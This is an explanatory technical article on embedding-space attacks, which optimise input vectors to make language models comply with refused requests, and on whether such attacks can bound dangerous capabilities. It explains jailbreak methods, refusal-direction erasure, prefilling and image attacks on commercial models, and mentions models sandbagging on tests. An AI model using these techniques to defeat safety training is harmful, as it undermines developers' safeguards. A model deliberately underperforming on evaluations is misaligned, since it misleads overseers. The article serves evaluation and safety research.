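# Embedding-Space Attacks as Upper Bounds on the Dangerous Capabilities of Language Models

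## Hidden capabilities and how a language model reads its input

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. The chat assistants most people know are language models further trained in conversation. Developers and government institutes test such models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. These tests can miss knowledge that a model has but does not display. The model may have learned to decline requests on a subject, or the testers may have worded their questions badly. An embedding-space attack is one proposed way to uncover such knowledge. It adjusts the numbers that the model reads in place of words, without changing the model itself, until the model produces an output it would otherwise withhold. Some evaluators hope such attacks reveal the worst a model can do.

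### From text to vectors

Before the model computes anything, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, for every entry in the vocabulary. That vector is the token's embedding. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the lookup as

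$$x_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_i^{(1)}$ is the vector that enters the first layer. Each layer $l$ then adds two terms to the vector:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention term (Attn) brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions. The MLP term, a small neural network, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

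After the lookup, the model computes only with vectors, not the tokens themselves. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens supplies 100,000 possible vectors for each position, but the layers can process any point in the continuous space that contains them. An embedding-space attack can use any of these points, whereas a typed prompt can use only the vectors in the table.

### What refusal training changes

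A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this and adds that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. In refusal training, which comes afterwards, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes, so that the model answers harmless requests and declines harmful ones. This training acts on how the model replies and does not directly penalise it for having the knowledge, so it may change the replies without removing the knowledge.

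Arditi and colleagues found a simple version of this in 13 openly available chat models. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the internal vectors for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a single direction $r$ in the model's internal space. Erasing that direction from the model's vectors sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, when asked about the physical benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B ordinarily lists flexibility, strength and relief from back pain. With $r$ added, it replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous.

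Both runs used the same weights and the same question, so the model had lost no information about yoga. Its compliance (whether a model does a thing when asked) had changed, but its capability (what the model can do) had not. A tester who saw only the second reply and recorded "no knowledge of yoga" would have mistaken a lack of compliance for a lack of capability, which is the mistake that worries evaluators of dangerous capabilities.

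Arditi and colleagues also built the erasure permanently into the weights and gave the altered models ordinary exams. Meta's Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, compared with 79.9 percent before the change. On school mathematics problems it scored 90.8 percent, compared with 91.2. Accuracy fell more on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.8 to 59.5 percent, perhaps because some of its topics are close to ones that models refuse. Refusal can therefore be removed with little loss of general ability, but these scores do not show whether a model that refuses a particular dangerous request has the knowledge to answer it.

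Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Many of the directions differed substantially. Erasing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent on requests unrelated to safety.

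Language models refuse some requests for safety reasons and others because they lack the requested information. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds using matched questions, such as requests for the phone number of someone who does not exist and for the private number of a real person. The replies look alike, and the model's internal vectors are partly alike too. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from these vectors also identified refusals due to missing information, with an accuracy of 80 to 86 percent. A reply such as "I can't help with that" is therefore weak evidence about whether the model is unable to answer or is refusing for safety reasons.

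A capability may stay hidden for reasons other than refusal training. Developers sometimes use unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, but it may remove less than it appears to. Researchers also worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

### What a failed test shows

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to plan, giving it tools such as a command line, keeping the best of many attempts, and using software that leads it through repeated rounds of work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If elicitation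 falls short, which evaluators call under-elicitation, the test understates what the model can do.

The gap can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. The model succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks in the original evaluation. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded on 71 percent at the first attempt and on all of them with repeated attempts. Treating the original score as an upper bound would therefore have underestimated the model's capability by a factor of twenty.

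The same is true of more recent models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports tests in which models could work longer before being cut off. AISI measures a model's cyber skill by the length of the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI concludes that a score still rising when the test stops is a lower bound. On a health benchmark, scores leveled off within the usual budget. Such a plateau is decent evidence that more of the same effort would not help, but a different kind of effort might.

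The logic is easy to write down. Let $P$ be the set of all possible prompts, $T$ the prompts that the testers tried, and $s(p)$ the severity of what the model does in response to prompt $p$. Then

$$\max_{p \in T} s(p) \;\le\; \max_{p \in P} s(p).$$

The left side is the test result and the right side is the worst case. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but failures don't rule out an untried prompt that would work. An upper bound would be a number $B$ such that $s(p) \le B$ for every prompt in $P$, and there are too many prompts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ strings of twenty tokens. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that such strings vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe, and concludes that testing through prompts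 can only bound the worst case from below. Many varied failures make it less likely that an easily found prompt would work, but they don't establish an upper bound.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that no evaluation based on observed behaviour can establish an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. For misuse by people, they allow a more modest standard, under which evaluators need only be better than attackers at eliciting capabilities. Evaluators might meet that standard, provided they have means that attackers lack.

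### Access to the inside of a model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights, the activations (the vectors inside the layers as the model runs), the gradients, and the ability to train the model further. A gradient gives, for each number in the input or the weights, how much a chosen result would change if that number changed slightly. A tester can therefore use gradients to work out which way to change an input, instead of guessing.

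Developers have reasons to limit white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) rates it as the level of access that permits the most accurate evaluations but carries the greatest security risk, because activations and gradients can help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model. An interface that runs the tester's methods while the weights stay on the developer's servers reduces that risk. When a model's weights are open, anyone can download, run and alter them, so attackers have the same white-box access as evaluators.

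### How researchers score the results

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets past the model's refusal, according to some judge. It is simple but sensitive to the set-up. Arditi and colleagues found that their edit to the weights of Llama-2 7B succeeded on 22.6 percent of requests with the developer's default system prompt and on 79.9 percent without it.

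The choice of judge matters at least as much. Some judges count any reply that lacks a stock phrase of refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published result in which an attack had reportedly succeeded 43 percent of the time against GPT-4 by translating the requests into Scots Gaelic. The replies they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 forbidden requests and a scoring rule. A second language model reads each reply, decides whether it is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not), and rates how specific and how convincing it is on five-point scales that the rule converts to the range from 0 to 1. The score is

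$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does fluent nonsense rated lowest for both specificity and persuasiveness. A reply rated in the middle for specificity and highest for persuasiveness scores 0.75. Compared with human ratings on this scale, on average the search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 and StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01.

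The formula combines compliance and capability into one number, which helps in judging how much an attacker gains but makes it hard to work out why a score is low. Souly and colleagues applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that any change in score had to come from capability. The attacks that were best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. An attack can therefore make a model more compliant but less capable, and the resulting score may understate what the model could do without that impairment. A high score shows that the model will answer and is competent, but it is weak evidence of rare expertise, because the researchers chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

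WMDP-Bio measures something closer to dangerous knowledge. It is the biology part of a benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to measure hazardous knowledge and test unlearning. Researchers still use it to test unlearning, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). Experts wrote multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work, such as methods for reconstructing viruses, and left out the most sensitive material. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The software records whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable, so a written refusal does not affect the score.

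Since guessing alone scores 25 percent on average, a model that knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected accuracy of $k + (1-k)/4$. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Che and colleagues studied, scores 70 percent, so by this rough estimate it knows 60 percent of the answers.

Li and colleagues use the questions as a proxy. A high score does not mean a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of a real project. They argue that a low score suggests the model lacks the knowledge needed to help. As a check, they tested two models on 122 more sensitive questions that they had kept private. Both models did about as well on these as on the public set, before and after unlearning. But a low score is evidence that a model lacks knowledge only to the extent that nobody could have raised the score by approaching the model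 differently.

An attack on the input vectors instead uses gradients to search a space that contains the vectors of every possible prompt, along with many vectors that no prompt can produce. If even this search fails to bring out a capability, can an evaluator conclude that no prompt will, and so obtain an upper bound on the model's capabilities rather than only a lower one?

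## How an embedding-space attack works

The technique behind these attacks began as an efficient way to adapt a language model to a task. Fine-tuning, the usual method, trains the model's weights further on examples of the task and produces a new copy of the whole model for each task. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) kept the weights fixed and trained part of the input instead.

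### Prompt tuning

Call the embeddings of a user's text $x$ and the model's weights $\theta$. Prompt tuning places a few extra vectors, $P$, in front of $x$ and adjusts them until the model assigns a high probability to the right answer $Y$:

$$\max_{P} \; \log p_\theta\big(Y \mid [P; x]\big).$$

The brackets mean that the vectors in $P$ come before those in $x$ in the model's input. A written prompt fits the same formula, but its vectors have to come from the embedding table. Prompt tuning removes that requirement. Because the model's probabilities change smoothly as a vector moves, the algorithm can follow the gradient in small steps. The resulting vectors are called a soft prompt.

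Lester and colleagues tried this on Google's T5 models with SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Soft prompts did worse than fine-tuning in small models, but the gap shrank as the models grew, and at 11 billion weights the two did equally well. In that largest model, even a single trained vector of 4,096 numbers gave strong results.

To see what the trained vectors meant, the researchers looked up the vocabulary tokens nearest to each one. The neighbours of a trained vector often formed a tight group, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", while the neighbours of random vectors did not. But the nearest words, read in order, made little sense as an instruction.

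The original T5 models in these experiments had learned only to fill gaps in text, and they marked each piece of output with special tokens. Soft prompts worked well on only two of the five model sizes, and some of the other models never produced a valid answer on many tasks and scored zero. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary text continuation for about a tenth as long as the original training, and after that soft prompts worked at every size. The extra training probably taught the models little about the tasks themselves. The earlier failure therefore matters for evaluators, because much of the ability was likely present even though the soft prompts didn't bring it out.

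### The objective and the update

Prompt tuning becomes an attack when the right answer is replaced with an unwanted one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) proposed optimising the input vectors of open-weight chat models so that the models start to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) developed the method and also used it on models that had gone through unlearning.

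The attacker first picks a target $y$, usually a short opening that agrees to the request, and then searches for a soft prompt $e$ that makes this opening as probable as possible. The cross-entropy loss measures how far the search still has to go:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x \,\|\, e),\, y\big) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta\big(y_j \mid x \,\|\, e,\; y_{1:j-1}\big).$$

Here $F$ is the model with its weights frozen, $\|$ joins two sequences, and $y_1$ to $y_m$ are the tokens of the target. Each term is the probability of one target token, given the input and the target tokens before it. If a target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability of the whole target is 0.02 and the loss is 3.9. The loss would be zero if the model gave the whole target a probability of 1.

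The attack starts from some initial vectors and repeats one update:

$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_{e}\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(x \,\|\, e^{t}),\, y\big)\Big).$$

The superscript $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient, $\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$, has one entry for every number in the soft prompt, and the minus sign moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, $+1$ or $-1$, so each step updates all the vectors at once and moves every number by exactly $\alpha$, however steep the loss is.

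In the 2023 experiments, the attack also worked without the sign function but took about ten times as many steps. Schwinn and colleagues later compared several kinds of gradient descent and found that the signed version was the most stable.

The sign in front of $\alpha$ varies between the papers. The 2023 paper prints a plus, which taken literally would raise the loss that the attack is supposed to lower. The 2024 paper prints a minus. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) also prints a plus, but correctly, because its formula uses the gradient of the target's log-probability, which the attack tries to raise.

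The target covers only the opening of the reply. The method relies on chat models' tendency to keep complying once a reply has begun by agreeing. The model generates the rest without further optimisation, and the loss does not reward correct or useful continuations. In some of the 2023 tests, Schwinn and colleagues saw the reply derail and repeat the same phrase.

### A worked example

Suppose a model reads a single vector $e$ of two numbers, and its log-odds of complying with a request are

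$$z = w \cdot e + b, \qquad w = (1, -2), \quad b = -3.$$

The probability of complying is $p = 1/(1 + \exp(-z))$ and the loss is $-\log p$, whose gradient is $-(1-p)\,w$. At the starting point $e = (0, 0)$, the log-odds are $-3$, the probability is 0.05, and the gradient is about $(-0.95, 1.91)$. The gradient's signs are $(-1, +1)$, so a signed step of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the first number and subtracts 0.5 from the second. The signs are the same at every step because $w$ is constant.

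| Step | Vector $e$ | Log-odds | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (1.5, −1.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | (2, −2) | 3 | 0.95 |

Now suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with embeddings $(1, 0)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Their log-odds are $-2$, $-1$ and $-6$, which give probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.002. The best text prompt therefore gets the model to comply about one time in four, whereas the embedding-space attack gets it to comply 19 times in 20.

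Rounding the attack to the nearest token does not make it work as text. The end point $(2, -2)$ is equally far from the first two tokens, so rounding gives either 0.12 or 0.27. Schwinn and colleagues also found that replacing each optimised vector with the nearest token embedding did not produce an effective text attack in real models.

Because the toy model's log-odds are linear in $e$, enough further steps would push the probability arbitrarily close to 1, even if $b$ were $-3{,}000$. Real models are not linear, so this guarantee does not apply to them, but an attacker who can choose any vector still has a great deal of freedom.

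### Variants of the attack

An attacker can optimise a separate soft prompt for each request or a single one for many. For $N$ requests with embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and targets $y_1, \dots, y_N$, an individual attack solves

$$\min_{e_i} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i \,\|\, e_i),\, y_i\big)$$

once for each $i$, whereas a universal attack solves

$$\min_{e} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i \,\|\, e),\, y_i\big)$$

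once for all of them. On the loss itself, the best individual attack is always at least as good as the universal one, because it could use the same vectors. The advantage of a universal attack is that researchers can optimise it on some requests and test it on others. A soft prompt that works on new requests is unlikely to contain the answers to them, so those answers more plausibly come from the model.

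The equations above append new vectors to the request and leave the request's own embeddings intact. The 2023 version added a perturbation $\delta$ to existing embeddings, so the model received $x + \delta$. Schwinn and colleagues switched to appended vectors in 2024 because they thought that altering the instruction itself risked overfitting, which could degrade the reply. Later evidence suggests that this risk is smaller than they thought. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) perturbs the request's embeddings in place. On every model in the study, the changes were so small that replacing each altered vector with its nearest token recovered the original text, and most of the replies stayed on topic. A model can therefore refuse a request but comply with a perturbed version that has the same nearest tokens.

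Some versions of the attack also limit the size of the perturbation. The usual rule is that the change $\delta_i$ at each position $i$ must satisfy

$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

which keeps each vector within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original embedding. If a step goes outside that ball, the algorithm moves the vector back to the nearest point inside it. In the toy case, with a radius of 1 around $(0, 0)$, the best reachable point is about $(0.45, -0.89)$. It gives log-odds of $-0.76$ and a probability of 0.32, hardly better than the best token. The third token, at $(-1, 1)$, lies outside the circle altogether. A bounded search can thus miss ordinary tokens as well as strange vectors, and its failure says nothing about what lies beyond the radius.

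Defensive work commonly bounds the size of the perturbation. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Xhonneux and colleagues did this with embedding perturbations whose radius was limited to a small fraction of the average embedding's size, and the trained models also resisted text attacks better. Fu and Wang offer an explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026). They prove an upper limit on the error under attack for a much simplified model that solves regression problems, and this limit tightens as the training radius grows. A bound on the perturbation makes less sense when the goal is to find the worst a model can do, and Schwinn and colleagues impose none.

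*Soft Prompt Threats* also describes a multi-layer version of the attack, which decodes the vectors at intermediate layers as well as the last one, in case they contain information that never reaches the final output. The last layer's tokens still serve as the input for the next step, so the model produces its ordinary reply alongside the alternative ones decoded from intermediate layers.

### How it differs from other attacks

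A text attack can use the same loss, but it has to end with real tokens. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023. It uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps would lower the loss, then runs the model on promising candidates to see which ones do. If a swap replaces an embedding $v$ with $v'$, the estimated change is

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (v' - v) \cdot \nabla_v \mathcal{L}.$$

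This straight-line estimate is reliable for short moves, but two tokens may be far apart, so the search needs many trials. An embedding-space attack can take steps short enough for the estimate to be reliable, which makes it much faster.

Text searches can also miss prompts that work. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* using GPT-2, a small, already old model. They first used brute force to find short prompts that made the model produce an otherwise rare token, so that every test problem had a solution. They then tried two search algorithms on these problems. The better one solved 11 percent of them, and 31 percent when it could use ten times as many tokens. GCG, a later algorithm, is considerably stronger.

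Anyone can paste a successful text prompt into another model, and some prompts that GCG finds on small open models also work on large commercial ones. Soft prompts rarely transfer, because each model's embedding space is arranged differently. Suppose a second toy model is identical to the first except that it stores the two numbers of every token vector, and of $w$, in the opposite order. Each token has the same effect as before, so the best text prompt still reaches 0.27, but the attack vector $(2, -2)$ now gives log-odds of $-9$ and a probability of about 0.0001.

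Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a general version of this. They consider two networks that compute the same function but whose internal vectors differ by a random rotation. A change to the input affects both networks equally, but a change to the internal vectors, when transferred from the first network to the second, is as likely to push the second the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect also shrinks to roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original, where $H$ is the length of the vectors. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about 1 percent. They also optimised universal soft prompts on eight language models and tested each one on other models with vectors of the same length. These almost never increased harmful output. They did work between models whose internal vectors were closely aligned, so an attack on one model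 may still work on a closely related model.

Prefilling is a simpler attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, for example "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence for open-weight models, points out that this does not change the weights. Like the embedding-space attack, prefilling exploits the model's tendency to keep complying once its reply has begun by agreeing. But prefilling inserts the agreement directly, using ordinary tokens, whereas the embedding-space attack searches for an input that leads the model to produce the agreement itself. Prefilling also needs no gradients, only software that lets the user write the start of the reply.

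Steering changes vectors inside the model while it runs, as Arditi and colleagues did when they added their refusal direction. Prefix tuning, which Lester and colleagues contrast with their own method, likewise inserts trained vectors at every layer. An embedding-space attack changes only the input vectors, and every layer then computes as usual. Unlike an embedding-space attack, steering can therefore put the inner layers into states that no input would produce.

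Other attacks change the weights. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive such changes, covers full fine-tuning and methods that need less compute, such as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Abliteration, the kind of permanent erasure that Arditi and colleagues tried, also takes little compute. Che and colleagues use the term model tampering for changes to weights or internal vectors. Embedding-space attacks belong in the same family, because an ordinary text interface does not allow them either. But fine-tuning creates a different function, which may reflect something learned from the new training data, whereas an embedding-space attack runs the function that the developer released on an unusual input. That makes the attack attractive to evaluators who want to know what a particular model can do.

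### Image inputs

People who use a hosted model can usually type text but cannot supply vectors, though image inputs are a partial exception. Carlini and colleagues describe the common design, in which one network turns a picture into vectors and a second component converts these into the language model's embedding space. The language model then processes them alongside the embeddings of the words, so the picture in effect becomes a soft prompt. Because pixel values are nearly continuous, an attacker with access to the weights can use gradients to adjust the pixels toward a desired reply.

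Carlini and colleagues did this with several open models, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and every attack made the model produce the abusive phrase they had chosen. At the time, text searches mostly failed at the same kind of task. But attacking through images is more limited than changing the embeddings directly, because the image components can produce only some of the vectors in the embedding space.

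A user of a hosted model can't access its gradients, so they have to optimise the image on an open model and hope that it works on the hosted one. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports tests on more than 40 models, in which no image worked broadly on models other than the ones used to make it. Images transferred partly between models that had started from identical weights. Gupta and colleagues explain this as they do for soft prompts, arguing that to the language model, an image is more like a change to its internal vectors than like a piece of text. When they optimised text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, some worked on every request when moved to another model, while others did nothing. They also made images that transferred, but only between models whose internal vectors were similar.

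Researchers have since made progress. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) aims to find a single image that gets models it was not optimised on to comply with many harmful requests. It adds random transformations during optimisation so that the image depends less on the details of any one model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks only the image-reading network, which avoids computing gradients through the whole model, and concludes that current models are still vulnerable.

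*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest results on commercial models. The researchers used openly available image encoders to optimise slight changes to images, so that a model would mistake one scene for another. They did this without querying the commercial models. The altered images succeeded 77 percent of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates of 77 percent on GPT-5.4, 82 percent on Claude 4.6 and 81 percent on Gemini 3.1. An earlier method using the same encoders averaged 36 percent. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably prevent the errors and sometimes made them worse. The attack also got unsafe images past content moderation.

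By late 2026, someone without access to a commercial model's weights can use a continuous input to change what the model reports seeing. But in these tests, an attack succeeded if the model described the wrong scene. This is a failure of perception, and it doesn't involve the model answering a request it would normally refuse or revealing knowledge it was withholding.

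## What it would take for the attack to be an upper bound

An evaluator who has a model's weights can run an embedding-space attack and record the model's highest score on a test of some dangerous capability. Four premises must hold for that score to be an upper bound on what anyone could get out of the model by typing.

- Containment: every text prompt is also a sequence of vectors, so the best vectors do at least as well as the best text.
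- Search: the optimiser finds the best vectors, or comes close.
- Attribution: what comes out was already in the model.
- Relevance: the score measures the danger at issue.

### Three scores

Let $s$ be the test score, from 0 to 1, that the model reaches on a given input. Three values of it matter:

$$S_{\text{text}} = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} s(p), \qquad S_{\text{emb}} = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} s(e), \qquad S_{\text{found}} = s(\hat{e}).$$

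Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of text prompts, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of vector sequences the attack can search, and $\hat{e}$ is the sequence at which the attack stopped. If $\mathcal{E}$ includes the embeddings of every prompt in $\mathcal{P}$, then $S_{\text{text}} \le S_{\text{emb}}$, because enlarging a set cannot lower its maximum. $S_{\text{found}}$ cannot exceed $S_{\text{emb}}$, since $\hat{e}$ is a member of $\mathcal{E}$. But $S_{\text{found}}$ could be higher or lower than $S_{\text{text}}$, and the evaluator needs to know which.

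Suppose the true best text score is 0.60, the true best embedding score is 0.95, and the attack finds 0.40. An evaluator who starts to worry at 0.50 would report a ceiling of 0.40 and pass the model, although some prompt would take it to 0.60. The error splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{found}} - S_{\text{text}} = (S_{\text{emb}} - S_{\text{text}}) - (S_{\text{emb}} - S_{\text{found}}) = 0.35 - 0.55 = -0.20.$$

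The first bracket is how much further vectors can reach than text, and the second is how far the search falls short of the best vectors. The search doesn't have to be perfect; in this example, it could fall short by up to 0.35 and still give a valid upper bound. But the evaluator sees only $S_{\text{found}}$ and doesn't know the size of either bracket.

Che and colleagues found a case in which a text attack outperformed every tampering attack they tried. They tested five text attacks and six tampering attacks, including an embedding-space attack, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any unlearning. The model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio started at 70 percent. The best tampering attack raised it to 71 percent, and the best text attack raised it to 75 percent. The four-point gap may be partly chance, but an evaluator who had used the tampering score as an upper bound would have set the bound below what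 a text attack achieved.

Computing the best text score directly, without using vectors, may be impractical. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, even when the task consists of a single question and answer. Nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses specially built transformers (the type of network behind current language models) in which finding the right prompt amounts to solving a hard logic puzzle, so the search may be easier on ordinary models. Gradient descent on vectors avoids having to choose among discrete tokens, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best vectors, and published searches have sometimes failed.

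### Where containment fails

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) contains an early version of the containment argument. Li and Liang compared trained vectors at every layer of a model with trained vectors at the input only, and wrote that the input-only version "upper bounds" any search over text prompts, because a text prompt has to use the embeddings of real words. This is true of the best possible vectors, as long as there are at least as many vectors as tokens in the prompt.

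Li and Liang's results show why the number of vectors matters. They froze GPT-2 and trained input vectors to make it turn tables of restaurant facts into sentences. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference sentences, one vector scored 48.1, ten scored 62.2 and twenty scored 61.9. Ten free vectors can reproduce any ten-token prompt but not every eleven-token one. The slight drop at twenty suggests that these scores are what training reached rather than the best the vectors could do. When they lengthened their full prefixes, which insert vectors at every layer, the fit to the training data kept improving while the test score fell slightly, a sign of overfitting.

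More recent work suggests that the benefit of lengthening a soft prompt can level off quickly. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts to give a frozen model the skills that an "expert" version had gained through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). On one mathematics model, 32 vectors recovered 90.0 percent of the expert's gain and 256 vectors recovered 93.1 percent. This result is encouraging for attacks with short soft prompts, but it covers only one skill. A typed prompt can also run to thousands of words and include whole documents, and no result guarantees that a few dozen vectors can match it.

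Capping the size of the perturbation shrinks the set $\mathcal{E}$ further. Che and colleagues capped theirs and applied it to the embeddings of the standard sentence that introduces the biology questions. One of their text attacks was a hand-written heading that presented the questions as part of an answer key checked by experts. That heading is longer than the standard sentence and uses different words, so their embedding-space attack was not guaranteed to do as well.

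Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, show that even a very narrow continuous search can change what a model does. To make replies safer, their method nudges the vectors of a prompt in random directions, has a moderation service score the replies for harm, and moves the vectors toward lower scores. On 2,000 harmful prompts written to get around safety training, the number of flagged replies from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 218 to zero. Every altered vector was still closest to its original token. A search this close to its starting point covers only one text prompt, the original, but it can reach behaviour that the original does not produce.

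When Saglam and Kalogerias reversed the method to look for harmful replies, it failed. They suggest that safety training surrounds a refused request with a broad region of further refusals, and that small random probes don't reach past it. But *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* obtained compliance with changes that also left every nearest token intact. So the failure was probably due more to a weak search than to a lack of harmful vectors nearby.

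Containment also fails when one soft prompt has to be used for every request, because a person writing text prompts can write a new one for each. Suppose text prompt A scores 0.9 on one request and 0.1 on another, and text prompt B does the reverse. Either prompt alone averages 0.5, but someone who picks the better one for each request averages 0.9. A universal soft prompt that scores 0.7 on both requests averages more than either text prompt alone, but less than the person who chooses between them.

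Che and colleagues made all their attacks universal, including the text attacks. One of the text attacks, PAIR, normally has a second language model write an entire prompt for each request, but they changed it to produce a single suffix for all the questions. This makes the comparison between universal attacks fair, but their best text score may be well below what prompts tailored to each question would reach.

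Many embedding-space attacks leave the request unchanged and append vectors to it, whereas a text attacker may reword the request, translate it or split it into parts. To cover all of these options, an embedding-space attack must be able to change every position the user controls by any amount, use at least as many vectors as the longest prompt of interest has tokens, and choose the vectors separately for each request.

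An attack with that much freedom can also write the answer into the vectors. Che and colleagues chose universal attacks to guard against this. Loosening the attack therefore strengthens containment but weakens attribution.

### What vectors can do that text cannot

Even where containment holds, $S_{\text{emb}}$ may be too far above $S_{\text{text}}$ to be of much use as an upper bound on it. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to the size of this gap.

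Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of questions, every transformer with fixed weights has a set of answers that no text placed before the questions can make it give with a small error. The proof assumes that the length of this text grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the answers. Earlier theoretical work had proved that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite set of answers. Yu and colleagues caution that the two settings differ considerably, so the theorems don't measure the gap between text prompts and soft prompts in any particular model.

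Zhang and colleagues measured something close to it in one case. They compared the next-token probabilities of an expert mathematics model with those of the frozen model it came from. A soft prompt closed 86.8 percent of the difference, mainly by making the frozen model check its intermediate results, while written instructions to check and verify closed at most 2.1 percent. Reading the trained vectors as their nearest tokens did not give a better wording either, because 84 to 100 percent of them, depending on the model, were still closest to the token they started from, even where they had moved a long way from it.

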